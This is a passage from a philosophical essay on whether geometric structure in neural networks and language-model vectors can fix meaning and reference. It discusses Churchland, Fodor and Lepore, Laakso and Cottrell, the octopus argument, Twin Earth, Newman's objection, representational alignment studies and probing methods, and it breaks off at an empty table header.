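2. Two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions.
3. The dimensions that matter for meaning are properties, such as redness or width of nose, so two dimensions are the same only if they stand for the same property.
4. To establish that your dimension and mine stand for the same property is to establish that two representations have the same content.

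So similarity of content presupposes sameness of content, which they call "just the old semantic identity problem back again". The face example supports the second and third premises. If the nose-width axis instead stood for the weight of the face's owner, faces close together in the space would no longer look alike.

A related objection concerns how the dimensions get their content. If "apple" gets its content from its position on the redness dimension, it would be circular for that dimension to get its content from its relation to "apple". Placing redness in a further space only postpones the problem, because the dimensions of that space need content too. Fodor and Lepore also ask why a theorist should locate apples in a space of colours rather than red in a space of fruits. They reject the reply that the basic dimensions are always sensory, because it would require building every concept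 from sensory qualities, which they consider an implausible kind of empiricism.

Churchland could say that the redness dimension is about redness because red things cause activity along it. Fodor and Lepore don't object to this, but they ask why the same shouldn't be true of "dog". If a causal link to red things is enough to make one representation about redness, a causal link to dogs could make another about dogs, and its position in the space would be irrelevant. I think this is their best point, because it also threatens versions of the theory that give up meaningful axes.

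The theory also has trouble comparing concepts between people. If the axes are neurons, no two people share a space, because no two brains have the same number of neurons with the same connections, and the theory doesn't define similarity across spaces. If the axes are properties, people's spaces differ because their beliefs do. If you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara, your concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that my space lacks. Two people with the same dimensions may still weight them differently, as when one thinks literacy matters more for philosophers and the other thinks it matters more for engineers. If every such difference counts, people almost never share a concept. Counting only some of them requires a rule for choosing which, and the geometry doesn't supply one.

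### Comparing spaces by their distances

In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell argue against the second premise of the central argument. They accept that a representation's meaning depends on its relations to other representations, but argue that comparing two spaces requires only the distances between points within each space, not matching axes.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose one network has two neurons and another has three, and both respond to the same three colour samples:

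| Sample | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 5) |
| orange | (4, 1) | (2, 3, 7) |
| blue | (1, 7) | (5, 3, 1) |

The coordinates have nothing obvious in common, and the networks have different numbers of axes. In network A, orange differs from red by 3 on the first axis, so the distance between them is 3. In network B, they differ by 1, 2 and 2, so the distance is √(1 + 4 + 4), which is also 3. In both networks, the distance from red to blue is 6 and the distance from orange to blue is √45, or about 6.7. The three colours therefore form the same triangle in each network, and we can establish this without knowing what any axis stands for.

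For real networks, the distances never match exactly, so Laakso and Cottrell calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. Doubling every distance in one network doesn't change the correlation, so the measure ignores overall size. Adding 1 to every distance in one network doesn't change it either, but arguably it should, because a triangle with sides of 3, 6 and 6.7 has a different shape from one with sides of 4, 7 and 7.7.

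They tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They reduced measurements of each sample's light at different wavelengths to 12 numbers, then presented the samples in four codings, which they compared to the senses of different species. The "real" coding used the 12 numbers directly, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The "binary" coding represented each number as eight binary digits, giving 96 inputs. The "gaussian" coding spread each number over five units as a bump of activity. The "sequential" coding left out the light measurements and used the three digits of the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627.

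They trained five networks on each coding, all with three neurons in the middle layer but with different random starting connections. They then compared the distances between all 196,251 pairs of samples.

| Codings compared | Correlation between inputs | Correlation between middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| real and gaussian | nearly 1 | above 0.8 |
| binary and either of these | about 0.6 | above 0.8 |
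| sequential and any other | almost none | somewhat lower |

Networks trained on the same coding had correlations above 0.87. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the size of the middle layer from one neuron to ten. Networks with one or two neurons failed to learn the task, but the rest developed very similar spaces, with an average correlation of 0.934 for both the real and the sequential coding. The middle layers' correlation with the inputs averaged only 0.23 for the real coding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so they were not just copying them.

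This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can compare networks with different numbers of neurons. The evidence about different senses is weaker. The real and gaussian inputs already had almost the same distances before any training, so the agreement between those networks is not surprising. Only the sequential coding differs drastically from the others, and in the second experiment, networks trained on it correlated at only about 0.3 with networks trained on the real coding. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low correlation to shorter training, and they may be right.

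The researchers also taught every network the same five colour labels. A network that has learned to separate five categories tends to place samples of the same colour close together and samples of different colours further apart, which alone produces some correlation. The experiment therefore shows that learners who agree on which samples are red can organise them internally in similar ways, but it does not cover people who disagree about rocks or Nebraska.

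The sequential networks are also an odd case for a theory of content, because they received no information about light, only numbers from a list that happened to be sorted by colour. Their middle layers still resembled those of the other networks to some extent. One could say that these layers represented colours or positions in a catalogue, and a correlation between distances does not settle which.

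### Churchland's reply

Churchland welcomed the test in 1998 as a decisive answer to his critics, and also changed his account of what gives a point its content. In the new version, which Shea quotes, a point's content depends on its position relative to the other contentful points in the space, and no longer on its position relative to the axes. The content also depends on the point's causal relations to "stable and objective macrofeatures of the external environment". This gives up the second premise of the central argument, since two spaces can now be alike without sharing any dimensions.

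Fodor and Lepore replied that the test can show that two people's brains are in similar neural states, but not that the people have similar thoughts, and they accused Churchland of conflating the two. Each axis of a neural space is a neuron, while each axis of a semantic space is a property that a thinker attributes to things. Fodor and Lepore added that two people who agree on some dimensions may disagree once others are added. You and I might agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but if you also think that rocks are livelier than turtles and about as abstract as numbers, it is doubtful that we have similar concepts of a rock.

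Shea thinks this reply fails because it still treats neurons as the dimensions of meaning. On his account, the vehicles of content are clusters of activation patterns, so adding a neuron to a layer doesn't add a dimension of meaning if the samples still fall into the same clusters. A cluster represents a property that its samples share and that matters to the network's task, such as being a vowel in NETtalk. The account allows for error, because a new sample can land in the wrong cluster. Two networks can also have clusters with the same contents in different arrangements, so Shea thinks they can share contents without scoring high on the test.

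I find this convincing as an account of the vehicles, but it gives position a much smaller role than Churchland originally did. The distances determine which activation patterns count as the same vehicle. What the vehicle represents depends on the samples and the task, and in these networks the task gets its meaning from the modeller who set it. Shea says that the middle layers have no original content of their own, although he thinks evolution or learning could do the modeller's job in a natural system. The answer to Fodor and Lepore's question about dogs is therefore that the content does come mainly from relations to the world, and the geometry helps to identify the states that stand in those relations.

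Park (2012) offers another defence in *The Churchlands' Theory of Representation and the Semantics*, and argues that a network's learning algorithm sets its standard of similarity, so nobody has to choose the dimensions in advance. This explains how a network comes to treat two samples as alike, but not what it treats them as, because the networks that learned from catalogue numbers also learned a standard of similarity.

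In the 2014 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on connectionism, James Garson concludes that Churchland answered the objection about comparing different networks but that two other problems remain. One is collateral information, which is everything else a person knows about a thing. Two people know such different facts about their grandmothers that the measured similarity between their concepts of a grandmother is bound to be low. Francisco Calvo Garzón raised this objection against Churchland in 2003. Garson calls it a deep problem for any theory that derives meaning from relations between brain states, and he leaves it unresolved.

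The other problem is that similarity may not be able to fix what a word denotes, or when a sentence is true. Fodor and Lepore use the example "Nixon is dead". On a standard theory, the name denotes Nixon, the predicate denotes the property of being dead, and the sentence is true if Nixon has that property. If the predicate instead denoted anything similar to being dead, the sentence could be true while Nixon was in a coma on his deathbed. Similarity also has trouble explaining behaviour. Imitation diamonds are very similar to diamonds, but someone who wants a diamond won't be satisfied with an imitation. Garson notes that most connectionists who favour similarity would reject some of these demands on a theory of meaning. They can reasonably reject a demand such as exact synonymy, but it is harder to see how they could give up the difference between being dead and being nearly dead.

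Neuroscientists now routinely compare systems by the distances between their representations, often with a method called representational similarity analysis. Researchers use related methods to align separately trained language models. These comparisons are hard to interpret even when the question isn't about meaning. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that they can lead to incorrect conclusions about how a system works, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* reports that the field has many competing measures and no agreement on what makes two neural systems alike.

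### Are concepts vectors?

The idea that concepts are positions in a space has recently had a revival, partly because of language models. In 2024 Piantadosi and colleagues argued that vectors are the most promising format for human concepts, because they can account for everything psychologists have found people doing with concepts. A geometrical theory easily explains some of these abilities. For example, people are faster to agree that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, which makes sense if "robin" is closer to "bird" than "goose" is. Other abilities, especially combining concepts into structured thoughts, used to look like reasons to reject vectors.

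Their main answer to the problem of structure is a technique called a vector symbolic architecture. They illustrate it with the birthplaces of American presidents. To see how it works, give each person and state its own random list of 10,000 entries, each either 1 or −1. Any two such lists will almost certainly be close to a right angle. To record that George Washington was born in Virginia, multiply their lists entry by entry, an operation written ⊙. Do the same for Lyndon Johnson and Texas, and add the results:

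y = (Virginia ⊙ Washington) + (Texas ⊙ Johnson)

This single vector stores both facts. We can find where Johnson was born by dividing y by Johnson's list, which is the same as multiplying by it because the entries are all 1 or −1. This cancels Johnson out of the second term, leaving Texas, and turns the first term into noise that resembles none of the stored lists. The result has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with "Texas" and about 0 with "Virginia", so Texas is easy to identify as the answer. Piantadosi and colleagues point out that similar operations can encode lists, trees, logic and whole programming languages.

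So structure is not a good reason to think that concepts can't be vectors. But the technique works because the lists are random, and random lists don't place similar concepts, such as robins and geese, near each other. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that the brain might store one vector for each concept and transform it differently for each task, using one version to judge similarity and another to combine concepts. Nobody has yet shown that human concepts work this way. Piantadosi and colleagues also list failures of 2024 language models at causal reasoning and analogy, but these failures are now weaker evidence.

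The proposal comes with a theory of meaning, which is that a vector means what it does because of its conceptual role, the part it plays in a larger computation. Piantadosi and colleagues explain this with fractions. A computer without built-in fractions can store a/b as the pair (a, b) and use these rules:

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac, bd)

(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

The first number in the pair is the numerator because the addition rule treats the two places differently. Nothing about the pair itself makes it the numerator, and neither does the multiplication rule, which treats both places alike. In the same way, they suggest, someone's concept of a postage stamp may get its meaning from its relations to letters, delivery and payment.

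The example also shows a limit of conceptual role. The two rules make (1, 2) behave as a half but don't determine whether it is half a mile or half a pizza. Piantadosi and colleagues accept this limit, since they describe conceptual role as an alternative to meaning through reference to the world. They discuss grounding separately and suggest that models trained on human writing may acquire representations that are easy to ground. Their evidence includes work in which GPT-3's similarity judgments reproduced the circular arrangement of colours.

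Fodor and Lepore argued in 1999 that vectors are mostly a new notation for old theories. For example, the traditional view that a concept is a bundle of features is the special case in which every dimension has only two values. This objection also applies to the new proposal, and it gets stronger the more flexible vectors turn out to be, because a format that can encode any theory of concepts does not favour any of them. Piantadosi and colleagues partly agree, since they present vectors as a way to unify earlier proposals and not as a rival to symbols. But the format still matters to psychology and neuroscience, because it affects what researchers should look for in the brain.

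Theorists also disagree about what counts as a concept. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, defines concepts as elements of deliberate conscious thought that people can recombine, as when someone combines the concepts of birds and flying to think that birds fly. A vector could meet this definition if a thinker used it in that way, but being a vector and lying close to the vectors for similar things are not enough. A colour-sorting network has regions for red and blue in its middle layer, but it has no deliberate conscious thoughts in which to use them.

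Whichever definition is right, distances alone don't determine what the points represent. One network could be trained on twelve hues spaced evenly around the colour circle, and another on the twelve notes of the octave, which also form a cycle. If each network arranged its points evenly around a circle, the correlation between their distances would be 1, but one network would be about colours and the other about notes. Laakso and Cottrell would never have matched a hue with a note, because they labelled every point with the sample that produced it. The labels recorded which things in the world the networks were responding to, which could not have been worked out from the distances.

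## Whether structure alone can settle what words refer to

A language model trained only on text gets no labels like the ones in Laakso and Cottrell's experiments. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a system cannot learn meaning, and they illustrated the argument with a story about an octopus.

### The octopus

Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. Its replies are convincing until the other islander wants to discuss how to build a coconut catapult or needs help fighting off a bear.

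The argument behind the story goes roughly as follows:

1. The octopus has access only to the form of the messages, meaning the signals and the patterns in which they occur.
2. What "coconut" refers to is not part of its form. It is a relation between the word and coconuts.
3. Nobody can work out that relation from form alone.
4. So the octopus cannot learn what "coconut" refers to, and neither can a language model trained only on text.

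Bender and Koller's conclusion is about understanding language, but Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that their octopus story raises the same difficulty about whether a model's internal states represent coconuts.

The catapult and bear examples are now weak evidence, because current language models give sensible advice about both and plenty of fluent English speakers could not design a catapult. But the third premise is about picking out a coconut, which is different from talking sensibly about one. Researchers were divided on the general question even before ChatGPT. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

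### Meaning without reference

One way to resist the argument is to deny that meaning requires reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, say that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "justice" and "wit" although there is no object to point to, and they understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people long used the two terms without knowing that. Even a physical thing like a postage stamp seems to have no essential physical feature. A country could print its stamps on clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps.

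On this view, something is a stamp because of its conceptual role. The octopus has learned part of the role of "coconut", so it has part of the concept but lacks other parts, such as what coconuts look like. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for only some concepts. They also think a model can learn roles from text, because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements.

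The idea is older than language models. Blouw (2017), in *Inferential Role Semantics for Natural Language*, places it in a tradition that includes Gilbert Harman and Ned Block, who in the 1980s used meaning to explain speakers' psychological states. Piantadosi and Hill borrow one of Block's examples, the equation f = ma, which states how force, mass and acceleration are related without defining any of them. Most people who use the equation cannot say what a force ultimately is, yet their thoughts about forces are still meaningful.

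For Harman, a conceptual role reaches into the world and includes the things people perceive and act on, whereas Block kept the role inside the head and added a second component of meaning to connect it with the world. The difference matters for a text-trained model, which could have at most a role of Block's kind. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that even theories that derive meaning from inference need some interaction with the world to ground it.

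Patterns in text may also not amount to conceptual roles. For example, "thank you" often comes before "you're welcome" but does not imply it, while "Lyon is in France" implies that Lyon is in Europe, though few people write both. "Hot" and "cold" have similar distributions but support opposite conclusions. Blouw trained his networks on example premises and conclusions, then had them generate conclusions from new sentences such as "Some kids are wrestling on an inflatable raft". Next-token prediction does not explicitly train a network to draw conclusions from premises.

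Piantadosi and Hill would answer that nobody can tell from a model's training task which roles it has learned, so researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. They have a point, and current models draw ordinary inferences so reliably that it would be odd to deny them any inferential roles. But inferences are judged as good or bad, and a probable continuation can be a bad inference. If most writers commit a certain fallacy, a model that predicts their text well will commit it too. Blouw thinks of inferential roles as part of the norms that govern a community's use of language, and a summary of what people usually write next is not yet a norm. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects the appeal to conceptual roles for a different reason: a meaningful utterance requires intentions that a language model cannot plausibly have. That objection applies to a model's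 outputs and leaves open whether its vectors have meaning.

### Twin Earth

Even if conceptual role is a large part of meaning, it may not determine reference. The standard argument is a thought experiment Hilary Putnam published in 1975. Twin Earth is a planet exactly like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet can tell the two liquids apart. A speaker on Earth and her twin have matching beliefs about what they call "water" and draw the same conclusions from them. Putnam holds that her word refers to H₂O and her twin's word refers to XYZ, so two words can have the same role and different referents.

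Suppose the writers of both planets had produced the same text, letter for letter, by 1750. Two models, one trained on each planet's text and both starting from the same random numbers, would end up with identical vectors. If one model's vector for "water" is about H₂O and the other's is about XYZ, the difference can only come from something outside the models, such as the origin of their text.

Piantadosi and Hill, who also discuss water, say that people enriched the concept when they discovered water's chemical composition, and "even revised their reference for the term". Putnam would say there was nothing to revise, because the word had referred to H₂O even before chemists discovered what water was made of. Piantadosi and Hill could accept this, since they allow reference to be part of the role of some concepts. A model trained on text might then lack that part of the concept of water.

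Twin Earth is a narrow objection, though. The two liquids are alike in every way anyone could have noticed at the time, so it does not show that structure cannot distinguish water from coconuts. Perhaps structure narrows what a word refers to down to "the clear liquid in the rivers around here", and the speaker's surroundings determine which liquid that is.

### Matching by shape

Piantadosi and Hill remark that the right relations between concepts allow you to determine what the concepts refer to. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard used this idea to attack the octopus argument's claim that reference cannot be worked out from form. His central idea, quoted in Ramidi and Scharp's *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), is that words people use together tend to refer to things that occur together in their experience. For example, someone describing a hike will probably mention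 mountains, trails and camping. The arrangement of word vectors should therefore resemble the arrangement of the things themselves, or at least of a person's or a camera's representations of them. If the resemblance is close enough, it should be possible to match words to things by comparing the two arrangements, without any labelled examples.

Søgaard's example is a radio tuned to a talk station and fitted with a language model and a one-pixel camera. From the talk alone, the model learns that "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts, and "yellow" and "turquoise" in less similar ones. Eventually the model's space of colour words has nearly the same shape as the camera's space of colours, and the radio can align the two to match each word to a colour. Søgaard adds that this works unless the colour words are spaced equally on a sphere.

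A small example shows why equal spacing is a problem. Suppose the vectors for four place names, a, b, c and d, are at the corners of a square with sides of 1, and four villages, P, Q, R and S, are at the corners of a square with sides of 1 kilometre. Of the 24 ways to pair the names with the villages, eight preserve every distance, because a square fits onto itself in four positions and can also be turned over in each. Across those eight, each name is paired with every village at least once, so the distances alone can't settle which village a name refers to.

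Now suppose the vectors are at a = (0, 0), b = (1, 0), c = (0, 2) and d = (4, 3), and the villages are arranged in the same way:

| Pair of names | Distance | Pair of villages |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | P and Q |
| a and c | 2 | P and R |
| b and c | 2.24 | Q and R |
| c and d | 4.12 | R and S |
| b and d | 4.24 | Q and S |
| a and d | 5 | P and S |

Every distance is different, so only P and Q are 1 kilometre apart, and the names a and b must belong to them in some order. Likewise, a and c must belong to P and R. Since a is in both pairs of names and P is in both pairs of villages, a goes with P. So b goes with Q, c with R and d with S, which is the only one of the 24 possible pairings that fits the distances.

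Søgaard is optimistic because real vocabularies are very uneven. He also used a few pairs of images and words to learn a linear mapping between the spaces of an image-recognition model and a language model. For images he had held back, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates about two thirds of the time. This is far better than chance, but the mapping was learned from labelled pairs, so the experiment does not establish that a learner could do without them.

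### Newman, Putnam and the cheapness of structure

The uneven example worked because we had already decided to compare distances between vectors with kilometres between villages. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed why such a decision matters. Bertrand Russell had argued that physics gives us knowledge only of the structure of the physical world. Newman objected that if this means only that some relation gives things a certain structure, it is true of any collection with enough members.

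To see why, take the four uneven vectors and four unrelated things, such as the Moon, a spoon, a cat and the French Revolution. Pair them up in any way, and write f(x) for the thing paired with the vector x. Then define the "gap" between two things by copying the distance between their vectors:

gap(f(x), f(y)) = |x − y|

Under this relation, the four things have exactly the same structure as the vectors. Each of the 24 pairings now preserves the structure perfectly under its own gap relation, so we learn nothing about the Moon from finding one that does. More data can remove the symmetry, since a larger set of points will usually be less regular, but it doesn't help with Newman's problem. Williams cites Newman as an early source of the worry that structural correspondences are everywhere. If a theory required only structural correspondence for representation, any structure would represent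 almost anything.

Putnam later applied a similar construction to a whole language, as Button and Walsh explain in *Structure and Categoricity* (2015). Let π be a rule that exchanges the objects in the world one for one. On a new interpretation of English, "Paris" refers to π(Paris), and "is a capital" applies to π(x) whenever it used to apply to x. "Paris is a capital" is then true if π(Paris) is one of the objects that π assigns to capitals, which it is exactly when Paris is a capital. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value. In Putnam's example, there are as many cats as cherries, and the rule sends every cat to a cherry, so "cat" applies to cherries without making any true sentence false. Even a complete and accurate description of the world therefore leaves reference open, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that enough text will settle it.

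The obvious reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, unlike cherries, are causally connected with our use of the word. Putnam answered that this is just more theory. It adds another sentence to the description, and he can reinterpret the word "cause" along with the rest. Critics found this unconvincing. Button and Walsh explain that if causation does fix reference, someone who reinterprets "causation" has simply misinterpreted it. Reference then depends on whether cats cause people to use the word, not on whether a sentence about causes comes out true. If that is right, a language model needs an actual connection to Paris, and reading a description of how "Paris" is connected to Paris does not supply one.

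Causes are less help in explaining what number words refer to, because numbers do not cause anything. Arithmetic is otherwise the ideal case for structure, because Richard Dedekind proved that one set of axioms, given a sufficiently strong logic, fits only a single structure. But Putnam's construction can still produce a version of that structure in which "27" refers to any object you like, and some philosophers have concluded that number words do not refer to particular objects. If they are right, a model that has learned how 27 relates to the other numbers may not be missing anything, though a model that has learned only how "Paris" relates to other words would still be missing something.

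### What happens when researchers try it

Experiments on matching language models with vision models avoid Newman's problem by fixing both relations in advance. Researchers compare the distances between a language model's vectors with those between a vision model's vectors, and the two sets of distances could easily fail to match.

The best-known experiments of this kind were offered as evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks converge on the same representation of reality as they grow and learn from more data, whether they are trained on text or images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turned each image into a vector, and a language model did the same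 for each caption. For each pair, they listed the ten nearest neighbours in each space and counted how many were on both lists. Stronger language models shared more neighbours with the vision model.

Koepke and colleagues found a modest overlap when they ran the test on one pair of models. The score was 0.135, so on average 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 for two random lists.

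Huh and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect convergence, as Ramidi and Scharp explain. Suppose the world is a series of events, and each kind of observation, such as images or text, gives every event a distinct record. Any two events then co-occur equally often in both kinds of record, so their pointwise mutual information (the statistic that word2vec approximates) is the same in both. Networks that learned this statistic perfectly would have the same geometry, apart from a rotation. Ramidi and Scharp object that much of what people write and draw does not record events. The word "dragon" has similar neighbours in English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents, but there are no dragons. Text and images can evidently share a pattern even when the matching items refer to nothing in the world.

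Two results from 2025 come closer to what the octopus would have to do, since they used no paired examples. One is vec2vec, a system built by Jha and colleagues that translates embeddings from one text model's space into another's without access to the original text or the first model. According to Ramidi and Scharp, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to about 0.92 with the correct ones. This is strong evidence that spaces can be matched by shape in practice. But both spaces came from text, so the task is more like translating between two languages than working out which objects the word "coconut" refers to.

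Schnaus and colleagues matched language to vision by searching for the pairing of words and image categories that made the distances in the two spaces agree best, as in the example of the villages. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 pairings, few enough to check every one, and the best pairing was completely correct in some cases. They then used a faster search to label photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, without any labelled examples. It got 51.1% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Bender and Koller had denied that a learner given a large amount of text and a large number of unconnected photographs could link the two, but they were wrong, at least on this small scale.

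It is much less clear whether this extends to a whole vocabulary. Koepke and colleagues repeated the neighbour test on larger collections, and the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same test. A small collection may contain only one other picture of a car, so it is the nearest neighbour in both models. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make of car. Agreement held steady when the neighbourhood was always 1% of the collection, so the models do share broad categories.

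Better descriptions helped, but the gains stopped at captions of 100 to 250 words. In a further test with long, detailed captions, Koepke and colleagues correlated the two sets of distances and found that text and images reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Stronger models had tended to align better, but this trend levelled off for recent language models when the researchers measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

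Part of the convergence originally reported may come from how similarity is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise its similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours survived. Koepke and colleagues think this agreement is coarse, because ten neighbours out of about a thousand items is a large neighbourhood.

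Other recent results are more favourable. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that newer language models do continue the trend if the captions are clean and informative, although text and images still align much less well than two models of the same kind. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models approximately match after a rotation. By contrast, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found that no linear mapping aligns the two, and they expect this to hold for larger models because they trace it to the data. A rotation is a linear mapping, so the last two results can both be right only if they compare different things or use different standards of agreement.

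Fine detail matters most for reference. Coarse agreement between text and images may be enough to distinguish animals from vehicles, but matching "Paris" and "Lyon" to the right cities depends on small differences between similar things, which is where that agreement breaks down. Still, failing to match a vision model is only weak evidence that a language model's vectors fail to match the world, because images capture only part of the world. Photographs do not show what a car costs or who designed it, and text may reflect those facts better than any image does.

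### Is a mapping that could be found one that the model has?

Ramidi and Scharp suggest that if the octopus had a camera, it could build a space from the images, try transformations until one fitted the islanders' words, and then produce a picture of a coconut without ever having seen one. This is a good answer to the claim that the octopus could never find out what "coconut" refers to, but it does not show that the octopus's states were about coconuts before it had the camera.

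Suppose a notebook contains only the six distances from the table above, between points labelled a to d, and exactly one group of four villages in an atlas fits them. If a surveyor wrote the notebook after measuring those villages, the letters stand for them, even if nobody ever opens the atlas. If a random number generator produced the list, the letters stand for nothing, although the same villages fit. If the surveyor had instead measured four villages in a perfect square, each letter would still stand for a particular village, but nobody could work out which from the distances. In these cases, what the letters stand for depends on where the list came from, while whether a mapping can be found depends on how uneven the structure is.

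A close mapping between text and the world can still be excellent evidence that the world shaped the text. Six distances might match by accident, but thousands would not. Vectors can reflect the world's influence in this way whether or not they refer to anything.

A defender of structure must restrict which mappings count without assuming what the words refer to. One option, associated with the philosopher David Lewis, is to count only natural relations, which mark real similarities between things, such as distance but not "gap". This answers Newman without mentioning reference, but it does not exclude coincidences, such as the villages that happened to fit the random list. It also suits some words better than others. Ramidi and Scharp mention John Locke's observation that the same water can feel hot to one hand and cold to the other, depending on where the hands have been. If "hot" reflects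 how things affect people, its relations to other words may not mirror any natural relation.

Another option is to begin with a few known pairs. In the square, knowing that a is P reduces the eight possible pairings to two, and knowing a neighbouring corner as well leaves one. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation by Aho and colleagues in which a learner had to match two new words with two new images. It was right about 80% of the time when it already knew 21 concepts, and about 90% when it knew 83. Known pairs are useful, but using them takes the reference of the first few words for granted. Newman's problem also remains for all the other words, unless something else restricts the relations. Søgaard points out that the octopus might learn some pairs on its own, because it could notice that certain signals arrive in certain seasons and so work out "winter" or "storm". It would then be relying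 on contact with the world as well as on structure.

The most promising restriction is causal, counting a relation only if it helped produce the text the model learned from. For example, the distance between Paris and Lyon counts because it affects what people write about trains, but the "gap" between the Moon and a spoon doesn't, because it has never affected what anyone writes. This requirement excludes Newman's invented relations, the random notebook and the XYZ on Twin Earth, and we can state it without using the notion of reference. Ramidi and Scharp hold a view of this kind, on which language models' outputs are grounded if the right patterns of co-occurrence are "caused in the right way".

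Their phrase leaves a lot to explain, because many things cause a text. Paris shaped what people write about Paris, but so did editors, fashion and popular mistakes, and a theory has to explain why the vector is about the city and not about them. Any such explanation relies on something besides structure to settle what the vector refers to. Williams would add that a system must also use the correspondence in a way that explains its success, which would exclude a mapping that exists only on a researcher's computer.

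## What has been found in language-model vectors

To look for representations of cities or colours in a language model, researchers usually train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a property from the network's activations. The probe is itself a mapping built by the researcher, so its success needs careful interpretation.

### What a probe can and cannot show

To look for latitude, a researcher runs thousands of place names through the model and records the activation at the last token of each name. The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

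estimated latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The researcher chooses the weights that give the best latitude estimates for some of the places, then tests the probe on the rest. If it also does well on those, the activations carry information about latitude. A nonlinear probe estimates latitude with a small neural network, so it can pick up more complicated patterns.

Unfortunately, the probe may do some of the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input. They therefore added a control task, in which the right answers are random. Their real task was to read parts of speech off the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary received one of the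 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real task, but the nonlinear one does nearly as well on a nonsense task, so its success on the real task reveals little about ELMo.

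*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make an odd comparison because they reward memorisation in a way that real language does not. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. Researchers can instead design a control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early steps worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how early a step was. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same step, which preserved the link between step and label but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 main probes, on versions of Llama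 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, still beat their controls.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that an activation contains the information, not that the network uses it. Similarly, a scientist can infer past rainfall from a tree's rings, though the tree doesn't use them as a record of rainfall. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the output changes as expected.

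### Colour

Colour words were an early test because text-trained models get no visual input. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the arrangement of colour-word vectors in three models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) with the arrangement of colours in CIELAB, a colour space whose distances approximate how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements matched significantly better than when the researchers shuffled the colours, and warm colours matched better than cool ones. But vectors built from simple co-occurrence statistics matched CIELAB almost as well.

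Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested behaviour instead of activations. They gave the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 a prompt that paired the names of the primary and secondary colours and some shades of red with their RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue light a screen shows. GPT-3 then had to name the colours for other codes, such as those for shades of blue. They ran similar tests with compass directions and with words like "left", using small grids of zeros with a single 1 to mark a position.

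Because the web is full of tables of RGB codes, GPT-3 might simply have memorised the answers. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the whole colour space, which gave the names new codes but kept the relations between them. In a further control, they assigned names to codes at random. The table shows how often one of GPT-3's three most probable answers was right for words that were missing from the prompt:

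| Words | True pairing | Rotated | Random |
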